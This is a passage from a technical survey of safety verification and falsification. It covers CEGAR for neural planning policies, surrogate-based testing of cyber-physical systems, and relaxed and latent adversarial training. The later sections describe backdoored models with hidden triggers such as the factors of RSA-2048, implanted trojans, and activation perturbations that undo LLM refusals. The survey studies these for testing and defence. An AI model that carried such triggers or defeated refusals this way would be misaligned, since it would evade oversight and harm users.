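*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) added CEGAR to the method, which made the verifier in this example automatic. The CEGAR loop can begin with no predicates. In the ten-state example, a single group would then contain both the start states and the unsafe state, so the first refinement would add the predicate "x is 9".

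Each abstract path comes with a sequence of actions, which the tool checks in two stages. It first ignores the network and checks whether the environment allows this sequence to lead from some start state to an unsafe one. If not, the failure is spurious because, as in circuit verification, the abstraction joined moves that no single run can make together.

If the jump in the ten-state example were possible only at 7, the abstract path from the start group to 9 would fail the first stage, since no run starts at 7. The tool would add the condition for the jump, "x is 7", as a predicate. States 0 to 6 and 8 would then share a group, creating a new false path in which the policy moves left from 8 to 7 and then jumps. No start state can reach 7 with one move left, so the tool would work backwards from the jump and find that x must be 8 before a move left for it to be 7 afterwards. Adding "x is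 8" as a predicate would separate state 8 from the start states, and the policy would then be provably safe. Each of these predicates is a weakest precondition, the least that must hold before a series of actions for a given condition to hold after them.

If the environment does allow the sequence, the solver returns one concrete run, and the second stage runs the policy on each state in that run. If the policy chooses the listed action every time, the tool reports the run as a real failure. Otherwise, the failure is spurious because of the policy alone, which Vinzent and colleagues call policy-induced spuriousness. The jump from 0 is an example of this, and it has no counterpart in ordinary predicate abstraction.

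The second stage tests only one run, although others may follow the same sequence of actions. Suppose the policy also jumped at 2. The solver might still return the run from 0, and the tool would classify that run as spurious even though the run from 2 is a real failure. An exact test would need a copy of the network for every step, and the method is designed to avoid such large queries. The tool can still find the failure later, because refinement never removes a run that the policy can make. Once a new predicate separates 2 from 0, the jump from 2 appears as a separate counterexample and passes the test. Given enough time and memory, the loop still ends with a correct verdict.

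### Two ways to repair it

The repair in the ten-state example is called witness splitting. It compares the witness with the state where the policy departs from the abstract path, and adds a predicate for each variable on which they differ. The predicate is "below the witness's value" if the witness has the higher value, and "above the witness's value" if it has the lower one. When the policy departs several steps into the run, the tool also traces these conditions back through the earlier actions, as it did with "x is 8".

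Ideally, the new predicates would follow the policy's decision boundary, which separates the states where it chooses a given action from those where it does not. A neural network's boundary can have a complicated shape, so witness splitting approximates it with cuts along individual variables. One cut may leave other false failures for later rounds to remove.

The other repair, concretization exclusion, does not use the witness and separates the disagreeing state from every other state. For each variable, it adds one predicate for values below that state's value and one for values above. In the ten-state example, ruling out the run from 0 this way leaves states 1 to 8 in a group that still contains start states and the jump at 7. If each round excludes the lowest state not yet separated, the tool must separate states 0 to 5 one at a time. It reaches the same proof after six refinements, with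 eight groups, while witness splitting needed one refinement and three groups.

In a 2023 follow-up, *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to place the cuts closer to the decision boundary. They used a solver to find which variables the policy's choice depends on near the witness, and split only on those. They also tried cutting between the two states instead of at the witness. Targeted splits needed fewer predicates to deal with policy-induced failures but took more rounds, and the total number of predicates usually ended up about the same.

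No version was consistently faster, though cutting at the witness did somewhat better than the alternatives. On 9 of the 16 policies that at least one version could verify, all the versions' running times were within an order of magnitude of each other, including those of a version that chose the variables and cuts at random. Running times also varied widely when the researchers repeated a test with different random seeds, since the cuts depend on which states the solver happens to return. The researchers suspected that their problems were too small to show a difference.

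### Results on planning problems

The 2023 experiments used three kinds of planning problem. In the blocks problem, the policy rearranges stacks of blocks, and a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. In the 8-puzzle, it slides numbered tiles on a three-by-three board, and certain tile positions are unsafe. In Transport, a truck carries packages over a bridge and must not cross with too heavy a load. For the blocks and the puzzle, some policies took move costs into account and others ignored them. The networks had two hidden layers with 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer. The researchers trained them by trial and error, with rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for unsafe states.

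With 12 hours per policy, witness splitting settled 20 of the 27 cases.

| Problem | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 blocks | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 blocks | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 8-puzzle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transport | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 7 |

The fastest safety proof took 9 seconds and the slowest almost the full 12 hours. Runs generally stalled at around 80 predicates, although the two proofs for the 8-puzzle used 123 and 128. Concretization exclusion was faster on 11 of the policies, mostly easier ones, but solved 3 fewer in total.

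On most problems, most refinements ruled out moves that were impossible in the environment, because the tool began without predicates and first had to add ones that captured the environment's rules. The exception was Transport, where 20 of the 22 refinements for one policy were policy-induced, presumably because the tool kept testing the wrong start state before it found one that led to a real failure.

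The order in which the tool searched groups mattered more than the choice of repair. It first explored the groups whose predicates best matched the unsafe condition, so that it could stop as soon as it found an abstract path to an unsafe state. Without this rule, witness splitting solved 13 policies instead of 20.

Vinzent and colleagues compared their tool with nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker and a successor to NuSMV, which Clarke and colleagues used. They translated each network into nuXmv's input language and tried six of its methods, including three that use CEGAR. None of them proved any policy safe, so the CEGAR loop also needed a way to reason about the network one decision at a time.

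The advantage was much less clear for finding failures. Together, the methods in nuXmv found unsafe runs for all six unsafe policies. On one of the 8-puzzle policies, bounded model checking took 17 seconds and witness splitting took 280. Witness splitting was faster on the three Transport policies, taking 1.3 seconds on one where the quickest nuXmv method took 246. All six failures were at most four steps from a start state, where bounded model checking needs few copies of the network. These results are good evidence that the loop can prove small policies safe, but little evidence that it finds failures other methods would miss.

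The Saarland group has also developed a method for testers who only want to find failures. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, run the policy repeatedly and steer the uncertain outcomes towards unsafe states. This found many more unsafe runs than choosing the outcomes uniformly at random. They then check whether a different policy could have avoided the failure. In the ten-state example, a failure in a run that began at 7 would be avoidable, because the policy could have gone left. If another car hits a stationary one, the stationary car's policy may have had no safe alternative. Developers can therefore use the test to find the decision that needs to change.

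*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, extends the abstraction from neural networks to policies that combine the outputs of many decision trees.

### Policies that were safe because they got stuck

Some of the safety proofs depended on an odd rule in the model. In the 2022 and 2023 versions, a run ended if the policy chose an action that was impossible in the current state, such as sliding a tile into a wall. A policy that got stuck early might never reach an unsafe state and so count as safe, even if it would have failed had the run continued.

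*Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) replaced this rule with applicability filtering, a common practice in which the policy takes the highest-scoring action among those that are possible. It tested the same networks as before. The 2023 tool had proved only two of the six 8-puzzle policies safe under the old rule, one with 32 neurons per layer and one with 64. With filtering, all six were unsafe. No verdict changed on the blocks and Transport problems.

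The earlier proofs were correct for the modelled system, but people usually run such policies differently. Red teaming can go wrong in the same way. If an agent attempts something harmful and the test environment returns an error because nobody implemented that action, the run may look safe.

The new rule made the solver's queries harder, because whether the policy chooses an action now depends on which other actions are possible. A straightforward implementation solved only the smallest blocks problems and Transport. Simplifying the queries made the method up to a thousand times faster, though it still solved four fewer blocks problems than the version without filtering.

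The same paper also ends each run when the policy reaches its goal. The earlier versions kept following the policy after that point, so they could in principle report a failure that would never matter in practice. This change did not affect any of the verdicts.

### When failures have probabilities

All these versions assume the worst case for uncertain outcomes. If moving a block could ever fail in a way that leads to an unsafe state, the policy counts as unsafe, however unlikely the failure is. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) instead checks whether the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state exceeds a chosen bound. The model can also contain uncertain outcomes without known probabilities, and the method still assumes the worst case for these.

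A single run is now rarely enough to show that a policy is unsafe, because its probability may be small. The counterexample is instead a set of abstract paths whose total probability exceeds the bound. The tool collects paths, starting with the most probable, until their total is high enough, then checks whether they correspond to real runs.

The paths must also share a start state, because each run begins in only one state. Suppose the bound is 0.5 and the tool finds two abstract paths, each with a probability of 0.3, for a total of 0.6. If the first path is possible only from state 0 and the second only from state 2, the probability of failure on these paths is 0.3 from either state, so the counterexample is spurious even though both paths are real.

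A probabilistic counterexample can therefore be false in four ways:

| | The environment rules it out | The policy rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| One path | No run can follow the path | Some run can, but the policy chooses another action |
| The set of paths | No start state allows enough of the paths | Some start state does, but not under the policy |

The tool tests the environment first, since those checks do not involve the network. It computes the highest total probability that the set of paths can have from any one start state. If that total does not exceed the bound, the tool adds all the probability that remains in paths it has not yet collected. If the new total still does not exceed the bound, the tool immediately marks the counterexample as spurious. Otherwise, it may collect more paths and check again.

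The tool repairs a false set by adding predicates that separate start states from which different paths are possible. In the example, the predicate "x is at most 0" puts states 0 and 2 in different groups. Vinzent and colleagues call this repair start witness splitting. They use the repairs from the earlier versions for false individual paths.

The final check, whether the policy really follows enough of the paths from one start state, is again incomplete because the tool tests only one subset of paths with the highest total, and another subset might have passed. As in the 2023 version, a missed failure leads to further refinement rather than a false verdict of "safe".

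The tool can also search for the probability of failure itself by moving the bound in steps of 0.05. This produces an interval that is guaranteed to contain the probability. The upper end comes from the abstraction, and the lower end comes from sets of paths that the tool has confirmed under the policy. The tool finishes when the two ends are no more than 0.05 apart. If it runs out of time first, its current interval is still valid.

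Vinzent and colleagues added random accidents to the planning problems. Blocks could fall onto the table, tiles could slip into unsafe positions, and a truck carrying more than one package could drop something. The tool completed 16 of 32 instances within 12 hours. For one policy that arranges four blocks, it took about two hours to show that the worst-case probability of failure is between 0.17 and 0.19.

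Ten of the 16 completed instances had a lower bound of at least 0.95 and an upper bound of 1. An upper bound of 1 is no guarantee, so in these cases the tool finished by finding failures without proving any limit on them. The other six had upper bounds between 0.19 and 0.41, which are guarantees.

The tool produced partial results on the remaining 16 instances. For five, it narrowed the probability to an interval less than 0.3 wide, such as 0.34 to 0.42, and for one the interval was 0.19 to 1. For the other ten, including all four Transport instances, it could establish only that the probability was between 0.1 and 1.

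Large counterexamples caused much of the difficulty. The tool had to collect more than 10,000 paths on eight instances, six of which ran out of time. Applicability filtering added to the problem because it tended to produce many low-probability paths, and 9 of the 13 instances with filtering did not finish. Established probabilistic model checkers did far worse. Of the five that Vinzent and colleagues tried, only one completed any instance. It took 180 seconds on a single six-block problem that the new tool finished in 79.

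## Testing a fast surrogate in place of a slow system

Policy predicate abstraction needs a formal description of the environment, which engineers working on a car or a satellite seldom have. They usually have a simulator instead, but a detailed one can be very slow. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) uses a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours in orbit. A search of a thousand runs would take about two months.

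The tool ARIsTEO fits a surrogate, a fast imitation of the slow model, to a few of the model's runs and searches the surrogate for failures. It checks each failure on the slow model and refits the surrogate if the failure does not occur there. The paper names CEGAR as the inspiration for this loop, but ARIsTEO only looks for failures and does not try to prove that there are none. Unlike an over-approximation, the surrogate may miss some of the real system's behaviours.

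### Turning a requirement into a score

ARIsTEO is a falsification tool, meaning that it searches for an input that makes a system violate a stated requirement. Each input to the satellite model gives the temperatures of four components over a whole day. For each component, ARIsTEO picks 16 temperatures within a permitted range and joins them with a smooth curve. The model outputs the satellite's orientation, and the requirement is that this stays less than 2 degrees from the target all day.

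A plain verdict of pass or fail would not tell the search whether it was getting closer to a failure. The tool therefore gives each run a score:

score = the minimum, over the 24 hours, of 2 − error(t)

A run whose error peaks at 1.2 degrees scores 0.8, one that peaks at 1.9 scores 0.1, and one that peaks at 2.3 scores −0.3. A negative score means a violation. The formula printed in the paper reverses the subtraction, which would give safe runs negative scores. The search can change an input slightly, check whether the score falls, and continue from whichever version scores lower.

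### Fitting, searching and refitting

The loop has four steps:

1. Run the slow model on one input and fit a surrogate to the result.
2. Search the surrogate for an input with a negative score.
3. Run that input on the slow model. If the score is negative there too, report a real failure.
4. Otherwise, add the new run to the data, refit the surrogate and return to step 2.

The loop stops when it finds a real failure or uses up its budget of runs. One run is enough to start with because it records the satellite's inputs and outputs at about 2.8 million moments. The surrogate is an equation that predicts the next output from recent inputs and outputs. A very simple one would be

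y(t) = a · y(t − 1) + b · u(t − 1),

where u is the input and y the output. Fitting means choosing a and b so that the predictions are as close as possible to the recorded outputs. The user chooses the form of the equation in advance, and refitting changes only the numbers in it.

Step 3 gives a definite answer about the one input it tests, much like running the original network in CEGAR-NN. Step 4 is weaker than the refinement step in CEGAR, which always removes the false counterexample. Refitting only brings the surrogate closer to the data on average, so the same false failure may come back in the next round.

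### Results on a satellite and five smaller models

Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-Taliro, an established falsification tool that searches the slow model directly. ARIsTEO uses S-Taliro to search its surrogate, so the comparison shows what the surrogate adds. Repeating the experiments often enough on the satellite model would have taken about 50 years, so they used five fast public models from the car industry, smart homes and health care, and repeated each test 100 times. To keep the comparison fair, they calculated how many rounds each tool could have completed in the same time on the satellite model.

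ARIsTEO found a violation in about 48% of runs and S-Taliro in about 24%. The paper reports this difference of 23.9 percentage points as "23.9% more violations". The gain varied widely between models. On a model of a car's automatic transmission, ARIsTEO succeeded in at least 85% of runs and S-Taliro in at most 13%. On the two smart-home models, both tools succeeded in about 7% of runs. These models have more outputs and shorter simulations than the others, which makes it harder to fit an accurate surrogate.

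The paper also reports that ARIsTEO needed 31.3% less time, although the average times it gives, about 19 and 25 hours, differ by only about a quarter. Both averages are estimates based on the satellite timings, because the five models run too fast for a surrogate to save any time.

The researchers tested three versions of the pointing requirement on the satellite model, with two sets of temperature ranges. ARIsTEO found a violation in every case, taking about four hours each time. S-Taliro found none in four hours on the two versions they tried it on, but each of its tests took more than two hours on average, so it had time for only one or two. ARIsTEO found every violation in its first round, before any refitting. The results are therefore good evidence for searching a surrogate, but they don't show whether refinement helps.

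### How a surrogate misses a failure

Suppose a device has one setting, from 0 to 10, and its error must stay below 2. The real error is 1.0 at setting 0, rises to 2.3 at setting 7 and falls back to 1.0 at setting 10. The tester doesn't know this, has run the device only at 0 and 5, and uses a straight line as the surrogate.

| Setting | Real error | First surrogate | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
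| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 1.84 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The line through the first two runs is 1 + 0.12 × setting. Its highest value is 2.2, at setting 10, so the search reports a failure there. The real device has an error of only 1.0 at that setting, so the failure is spurious and the tool refits the line to all three runs. The new line is flat and predicts an error of 1.2 at every setting. The next search finds no failures, although the device still fails at setting 7.

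Refitting removed the false failure, but it also lowered the prediction at setting 7 from 1.84 to 1.2, further from the true value of 2.3. This cannot happen in CEGAR, where refinement never removes a real failure.

The loop also cannot detect this mistake, because it runs the real system only on inputs where the surrogate predicts a failure. It can correct false alarms, but it cannot find failures that the surrogate misses. A curve would fit the three runs better than a line, but it would reveal the failure only if it happened to rise above 2 where the failure occurs. Finding no failures in a surrogate therefore does not prove that the real system has none. The failures that the loop does report are as reliable as the model used to check them.

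### Replacing only the controller

ARIsTEO replaces the whole model. With a learned policy, the neural network itself may be the slow part. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, measured one falsification run on a simulated self-driving car and found that the network took 79% of the time. Their tool, Synthify, replaces the network with a short program and leaves the rest of the simulation unchanged. For the car, the program is a single formula:

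steering = 0.207 × heading angle − 0.313 × distance from the centre line − 0.272

Synthify finds the coefficients by making small random changes to them and moving towards those that best reproduce the network's outputs. It then searches for failures with the program in control and repeats each one with the network. If a failure is spurious, Synthify adjusts the coefficients once, using a simulation that starts from that failure. Further adjustments might fit the program too closely to that case.

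Shi and colleagues tested Synthify on eight control tasks, including balancing a pole, flying a quadcopter and driving cars in a platoon. Synthify found a violation in all 50 trials on each task, while PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-Taliro, found one in 54.5% of trials on average. On the five tasks where both tools succeeded, Synthify took an average of 2.6 seconds to find a violation, compared with 33.2 for PSY-TaLiRo. The researchers left out seven other tasks because the controllers had never violated their requirements in earlier experiments. The results therefore show how well Synthify finds failures in controllers already known to be unsafe, which is easier than finding a rare failure in one that looks safe.

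This study also tested the tool without refinement. The success rate fell from 100% to 87.5%, so most of the gain came from the initial program. Another part of the tool tries to violate one requirement at a time, such as that the car not drift too far left, so that the search doesn't keep returning to whichever is easiest to violate. Removing this part left the success rate at 100%, but the tool found violations for 46% of the requirements, down from 83.9%.

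Overall accuracy was a poor guide to the number of false failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quadcopter program's outputs differed from the network's by 0.10 on average, and it produced an average of 6.3 false failures. The oscillator program's outputs differed by 0.40 on average, but it produced no false failures. For falsification, the surrogate mainly needs to identify dangerous inputs correctly. Menghi and colleagues had chosen their equation on similar grounds. They tried 35 candidates and compared how often and how quickly each led to a real violation, without measuring how well it predicted. A low count of false failures is no evidence that the surrogate is complete, because a surrogate that never failed would produce none.

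Formulas of this kind suit controllers that take a few numbers as input. An image contains thousands of values, each of which would need its own coefficient, and Shi and colleagues leave such inputs to future work.

### Choosing which simulator to pay for

Once a faster surrogate had replaced the network, simulating the physical environment took 66% of Synthify's running time. Engineers can reduce this time by using a faster simulator that leaves out some detail. Multi-fidelity falsification uses both fast, less detailed simulators and slow, more detailed ones, and chooses which one to run for each test. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022) were the first to apply Bayesian optimisation to this choice, in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*.

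Their method keeps a statistical model of the safety score, which gives a prediction for every untested input and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. The model links the two simulators with the equation

expensive score = η × cheap score + gap,

where η is a constant and the gap is a correction that varies with the input. The method learns both from the tests it has run. For each possible test, it estimates how much the result would reveal about the worst input, divides this by the cost of the simulator, and runs the test with the highest value.

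In the 2022 experiments, the fast simulator was a copy of the slow one with noisy sensors or with values rounded to two decimal places. The researchers assumed that a slow run took five times as long as a fast one. On three control tasks, the method used between 10% and 24% fewer slow runs than a search that used only the slow simulator. However, the algorithm has no separate step for repeating a failure from the fast simulator in the slow one, so its counts may include spurious failures.

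Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, added that check. They also replaced the assumed costs with measured ones, based on how fast each simulator runs and how closely its results match those of the most detailed one. They tested the method with two and three simulators on two control tasks and three driving tasks.

The computing time needed to find one real failure fell by between 2.7% and 70%, depending on the task and the number of simulators. But when both methods ran the same number of tests, searching only in the best and slowest simulator found more real failures on four of the five tasks. The method therefore helps testers who are short of computing time, but it is a worse choice for those who have enough to run every test in the best simulator.

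A third simulator did not always help. In the task where a car lets others merge onto a highway, the method ran half of its tests in the slow simulator when it had three simulators, compared with 8.3% when it had two. The researchers also note that a linear link between the scores may be inadequate for complicated systems.

Rerunning the fast simulator's failures on the slow one removes false alarms but does not catch failures that the fast simulator missed. The gap term can compensate if the method has already recorded disagreements between the simulators on similar inputs. *SimFusion* (2026) trains a classifier to predict whether a fast and a slow driving simulator will agree on a scenario, and uses the prediction to decide which to run. In tests with four driving simulators and three types of scenario, it found more failures, and a wider range of them, than searches that used one simulator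 or a fitted surrogate. This approach can reduce missed failures as long as the classifier correctly predicts where the fast simulator will be wrong.

### Adding the behaviours that a surrogate lacks

A surrogate can also learn from real failures. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, did this for the part of a self-driving car that interprets camera images. They wanted to design a controller that stays safe when perception is wrong. Designing it against the full simulator, with its rendered images, would have been too hard, so they replaced the perception system with a simple surrogate. For each true position of the car, the surrogate gives a range of estimates the perception system might produce.

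The surrogate initially assumes perfect perception, and the method designs a controller that is safe under that assumption. A falsification tool then tests the controller in the full simulator. The failures it finds need no further check because the tests already include the real perception system. The method uses the perception errors in those failures to widen the surrogate's ranges, then designs a new controller to handle those errors.

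This reverses the direction of CEGAR, because the surrogate starts with too few behaviours and gains real ones. Adding them corrects the kind of mistake in the straight-line example. This works only because the search runs on the full simulator, so the surrogate saves time in designing the controller but not in finding failures.

In one test, the car had to brake for traffic cones without being hit from behind, and a neural network estimated the distance to the cones. The first controller relied on this estimate once it fell below 25 metres. Testing showed that the network sometimes greatly underestimated the distance, which made the car brake so early that the one behind hit it. In the next round, the remaining failures all involved a broken-down car of nearly the same colour as the cones. The final controller ignored any estimate above 16.5 metres, and the falsification tool found no more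 failures. The finding about colour may be as useful to a red team as the new controller, because it identifies a condition under which the network is unreliable.

Ghosh and colleagues do not claim that their surrogate is an over-approximation, and they warn that finding no counterexample does not guarantee safety. The surrogate assumes zero perception error wherever the method has no data from failures, so its assumptions are most optimistic in situations where the search has not yet found a problem.

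### Newer surrogates and ways to search them

ARIsTEO is still used for comparison. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists it among eight tools with results in the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for such tools. Another of the eight, FalCAuN, learns a finite-state machine from the system's behaviour and runs a model checker on it. This closely resembles the original CEGAR, but the model checker exhaustively searches only the learned machine, which may lack some of the real system's behaviours.

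*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) also uses a more powerful search. It trains a neural network to predict how the system changes over time, converts the network into explicit formulas, and uses optimal control to compute an input that should cause a failure. It still has to run that input on the real system, because an input that is optimal for the surrogate may not make the real system fail.

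Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared two surrogates within one tool, FlexiFal. The first is a neural network trained on simulated runs. Standard tools for attacking or verifying neural networks can then search it for failures, which applies methods designed for single decisions to a whole system. If a failure is spurious, FlexiFal excludes that input from the search without changing the network. It can't return the same spurious failure again, but it may return a nearly identical one.

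The second surrogate is a decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions with simple conditions and predicts a safety score for each region. FlexiFal picks the regions with negative scores and runs the real system on random inputs from them. If it finds too few failures, it adds the new runs to its data and builds a new tree. If no region has a negative score, it searches the region with the lowest score. This partly addresses false reassurance, because the tool keeps testing the real system even when the surrogate predicts that every input is safe. In the straight-line example, this rule would have led to more runs of the device instead of ending the search.

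The tree found failures on 33 of 37 test problems and the network on 14. The network could not handle the form of the requirement in 13 problems, but among the other 24, the tree still found failures on 23 and the network on 14. In a model of an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, the tree also found failures that most of the tools in the 2024 competition had missed. However, it needed more simulations than those tools on most problems, which is a serious drawback when each simulation takes 84 minutes.

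Because the tree describes a whole region, finding more failures after the first takes few extra simulations. On the F-16 model, Kundu and colleagues needed 400 simulations to find one failure and only 500 to find 50. Engineers can also read the conditions that define the region to see when the aircraft is likely to crash.

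## Searching for descriptions of dangerous inputs

FlexiFal's decision tree describes a region of dangerous inputs, from which the tool can easily generate inputs to test. For a language model, a description may be easy to write even when nobody can produce an input that fits it. In relaxed adversarial training, an idea from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the adversary only has to provide the description. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) turned the idea into a formal proposal.

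In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably, and training penalises the model for each one. "Unacceptable" is a narrow category that excludes honest mistakes and failures to do anything useful, but might include deceiving the user. Christiano hopes that developers can be satisfied with a model that performs well on average and never behaves unacceptably, and that this requirement makes training only slightly harder.

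### An input that nobody can construct

RSA-2048 is a very large number from a public factoring challenge, the product of two primes that nobody had published when Hubinger wrote. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those primes. The model can recognise them by multiplying two numbers, but even an adversary who understood the model perfectly could not construct the input without first finding the primes. The model would pass every round of adversarial training and then misbehave once someone published them.

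An adversary that cannot factor RSA-2048 can still write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. The same difficulty arises with any trigger that is easier to recognise than to produce.

Additional ordinary testing would not solve the problem. Hubinger assumes at the start that every failure rate is equally likely, and calculates that after n clean trials, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in the next m uses of a model is m / (m + n + 1). After a million clean trials, the chance is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and 50% over the next million. But the formula applies only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as those in the trials, and a model with the RSA-2048 trigger fails only on inputs from outside that distribution.

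Christiano sets two requirements for pseudo-inputs. A model must be able to avoid unacceptable behaviour on all of them easily enough, and if it does fail on one, the adversary must be able to find that pseudo-input easily. The first requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave acceptably on them.

### Estimating the chance of failure

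Drawing a line between fair and unfair descriptions is awkward, so Hubinger weights each description by how likely it is to come true. The chance of unacceptable behaviour on an input in deployment is then approximately

max over descriptions α of P(α holds) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given that α holds).

An unfair description now does little harm, because it is very unlikely to hold for a model that is safe.

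Suppose a model will receive a million inputs and behave unacceptably on 220 of them. Of these, 200 contain a date in 2030 and the other 20 contain the factors of RSA-2048.

| Description | Chance that it holds | Chance of failure if it holds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date is in 2030 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| The input contains the factors | 0.00002 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Either of the above | 0.01002 | about 0.022 | 0.00022 |

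If the adversary may use only the first two descriptions, the estimate is 0.0002, slightly below the true value of 0.00022. Each product is the chance that the description holds and the model fails, so it can never exceed the total chance of failure, but it can be much lower. If the model had 100 separate triggers, each causing ten failures per million inputs, the best description of a single trigger would give an estimate of 0.00001, while the true chance would be 0.001.

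Hubinger states that the approximation is exact only if some description picks out precisely the inputs on which the model fails. A commenter on the post objected that this condition is too strict. The description "any input at all" also gives the exact answer, because it holds with probability 1 and the second factor is then the total chance of failure. The approximation is exact as long as the description with the highest product covers every failure. That description may also cover acceptable inputs, and the one in the last row of the table covers 9,800 of them.

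The objection also shows that an exact formula may not help. If the description is "any input at all", the second factor is the original question, and if the description is "an input on which the model fails", the first factor is the original question. A useful description divides the question into two parts that are easier to estimate.

In the proposal, the estimates come from an overseer, which could be a person who consults the model itself. A probability may not be well defined when the description concerns a mathematical fact, so Hubinger suggests asking for a price instead. The overseer considers a contract that pays one dollar if the description holds and the model fails, and refunds the purchase price if the description doesn't hold. A fair price of 90 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.9. Because these are estimates, their product is no longer guaranteed not to exceed the true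 chance of failure.

### When no matching input turns up

A pseudo-input is a predicate on inputs, so it corresponds to a group of states in CEGAR. A pseudo-input on which the overseer expects unacceptable behaviour corresponds to an abstract counterexample. Its concretization is an input that satisfies the predicate and makes the model fail. The counterexample is spurious if no input satisfies the predicate, or if the model behaves acceptably on every input that does.

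The correspondence fails at the checking step. A verifier can prove that an abstract counterexample for a circuit is spurious, but a tester who can't construct an input to match a description hasn't proved that none exists. The RSA-2048 description certainly has a match, because the number is not prime. Nobody knew in 2019 whether any input matched another of Hubinger's examples, "an input that contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis".

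An input matching a description may exist even if no one has found it yet. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude produced a proof in November 2026, written as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. A tester who dismissed a description of such a proof as spurious in 2019 would have discarded a trigger that an input can now set off. Until someone finds a match or proves that none exists, a reported failure of this kind is neither confirmed nor refuted.

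Hubinger counts the overseer's uncertainty against the model. The overseer is uncertain by default and clears a description only if the model is transparent enough that any unacceptable behaviour would be visible. Like an over-approximation, this rule errs towards false alarms rather than missed failures, but it depends on the overseer's judgement instead of a proof. An opaque model therefore fails even if it is harmless. Hubinger thinks the hardest condition to meet is that some capable model is transparent enough to pass.

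The methods also respond differently to a failure. CEGAR refines the abstraction and leaves the system unchanged, whereas relaxed adversarial training changes the model, so training on a false alarm penalises the model for something it would never do. Another commenter worried that training against the overseer's verdict could produce a model whose failures are merely harder to detect.

To judge a model on inputs that nobody can construct, the overseer has to know which conditions the model can recognise and how they affect its decisions. Hubinger argues that this is more manageable than it sounds, since a condition the model can't detect won't change its behaviour. The overseer still needs tools for understanding the inside of a network, which the proposal leaves to future research.

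### Changing the activations instead of the input

A tester can also alter the values inside a network's layers, called activations, without first understanding them. In the RSA-2048 example, some activations must encode that the factors are present. The tester might cause the failure by setting these directly, without factoring the number, although a model could spread this information across its activations in a way that is hard to find.

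Latent adversarial training uses such changes to make networks more robust. Researchers had already applied it to image classifiers when Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested it as a defence against failures that developers have not identified. They divide the network into a first part f, which turns an input x into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an output. The adversary adds a perturbation δ to the activations, and training chooses the network's weights to minimise

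the sum, over the training examples, of max over δ of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where y is the correct output and δ may be no larger than a fixed size ε. The adversary looks for the perturbation that does the most damage, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. Activations vary continuously, so the adversary can calculate which small change increases the loss fastest. It can't do this directly with text, which changes one whole token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

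The perturbed activations do not form an over-approximation. Suppose a layer has a single activation, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2 on the training inputs and 6 on a rare input, and the network fails whenever the value is above 2.4. With perturbations of up to 0.5, the adversary can reach 2.5 and finds a failure there, although no input produces that value. It can't reach 6, where the real failure lies. Like a fitted surrogate, the search can therefore both raise false alarms and miss real failures.

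Even so, the false alarm at 2.5 may be useful, because it comes from the same mistake as the failure at 6, and training that corrects one may correct the other. Casper and colleagues rely on this possibility. They acknowledge that real inputs cannot produce some activations, but they think the extra freedom lets the method cover failures that developers have missed. To stay near realistic values, they keep each perturbed activation within the range seen in the current batch of examples.

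Their experiments used networks with implanted trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They then trained the networks further without showing them the triggers. On an image classifier, this training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to unfamiliar attacks 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% for those triggered by natural features of an image. On a text classifier, it was about 1% for both attacks and trojans. In some configurations, a language model became more susceptible to its trojan after either kind of training.

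These results support latent adversarial training as a partial repair, especially for image classifiers. The method is less useful to a red team because it never produces an input that triggers the failure. Developers may remove a trojan, or fail to remove it, without learning that it existed.

### Perturbations that undo refusals

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how such perturbations affect refusals of harmful requests by adding random ones to the activations of 12 open language models, one layer at a time. In two of the chat models, a perturbation in at least one layer undid the refusal for about nine in ten harmful requests. Perturbing only the most vulnerable layer undid it for less than half of the requests in each model, so much of the total came from trying every layer.

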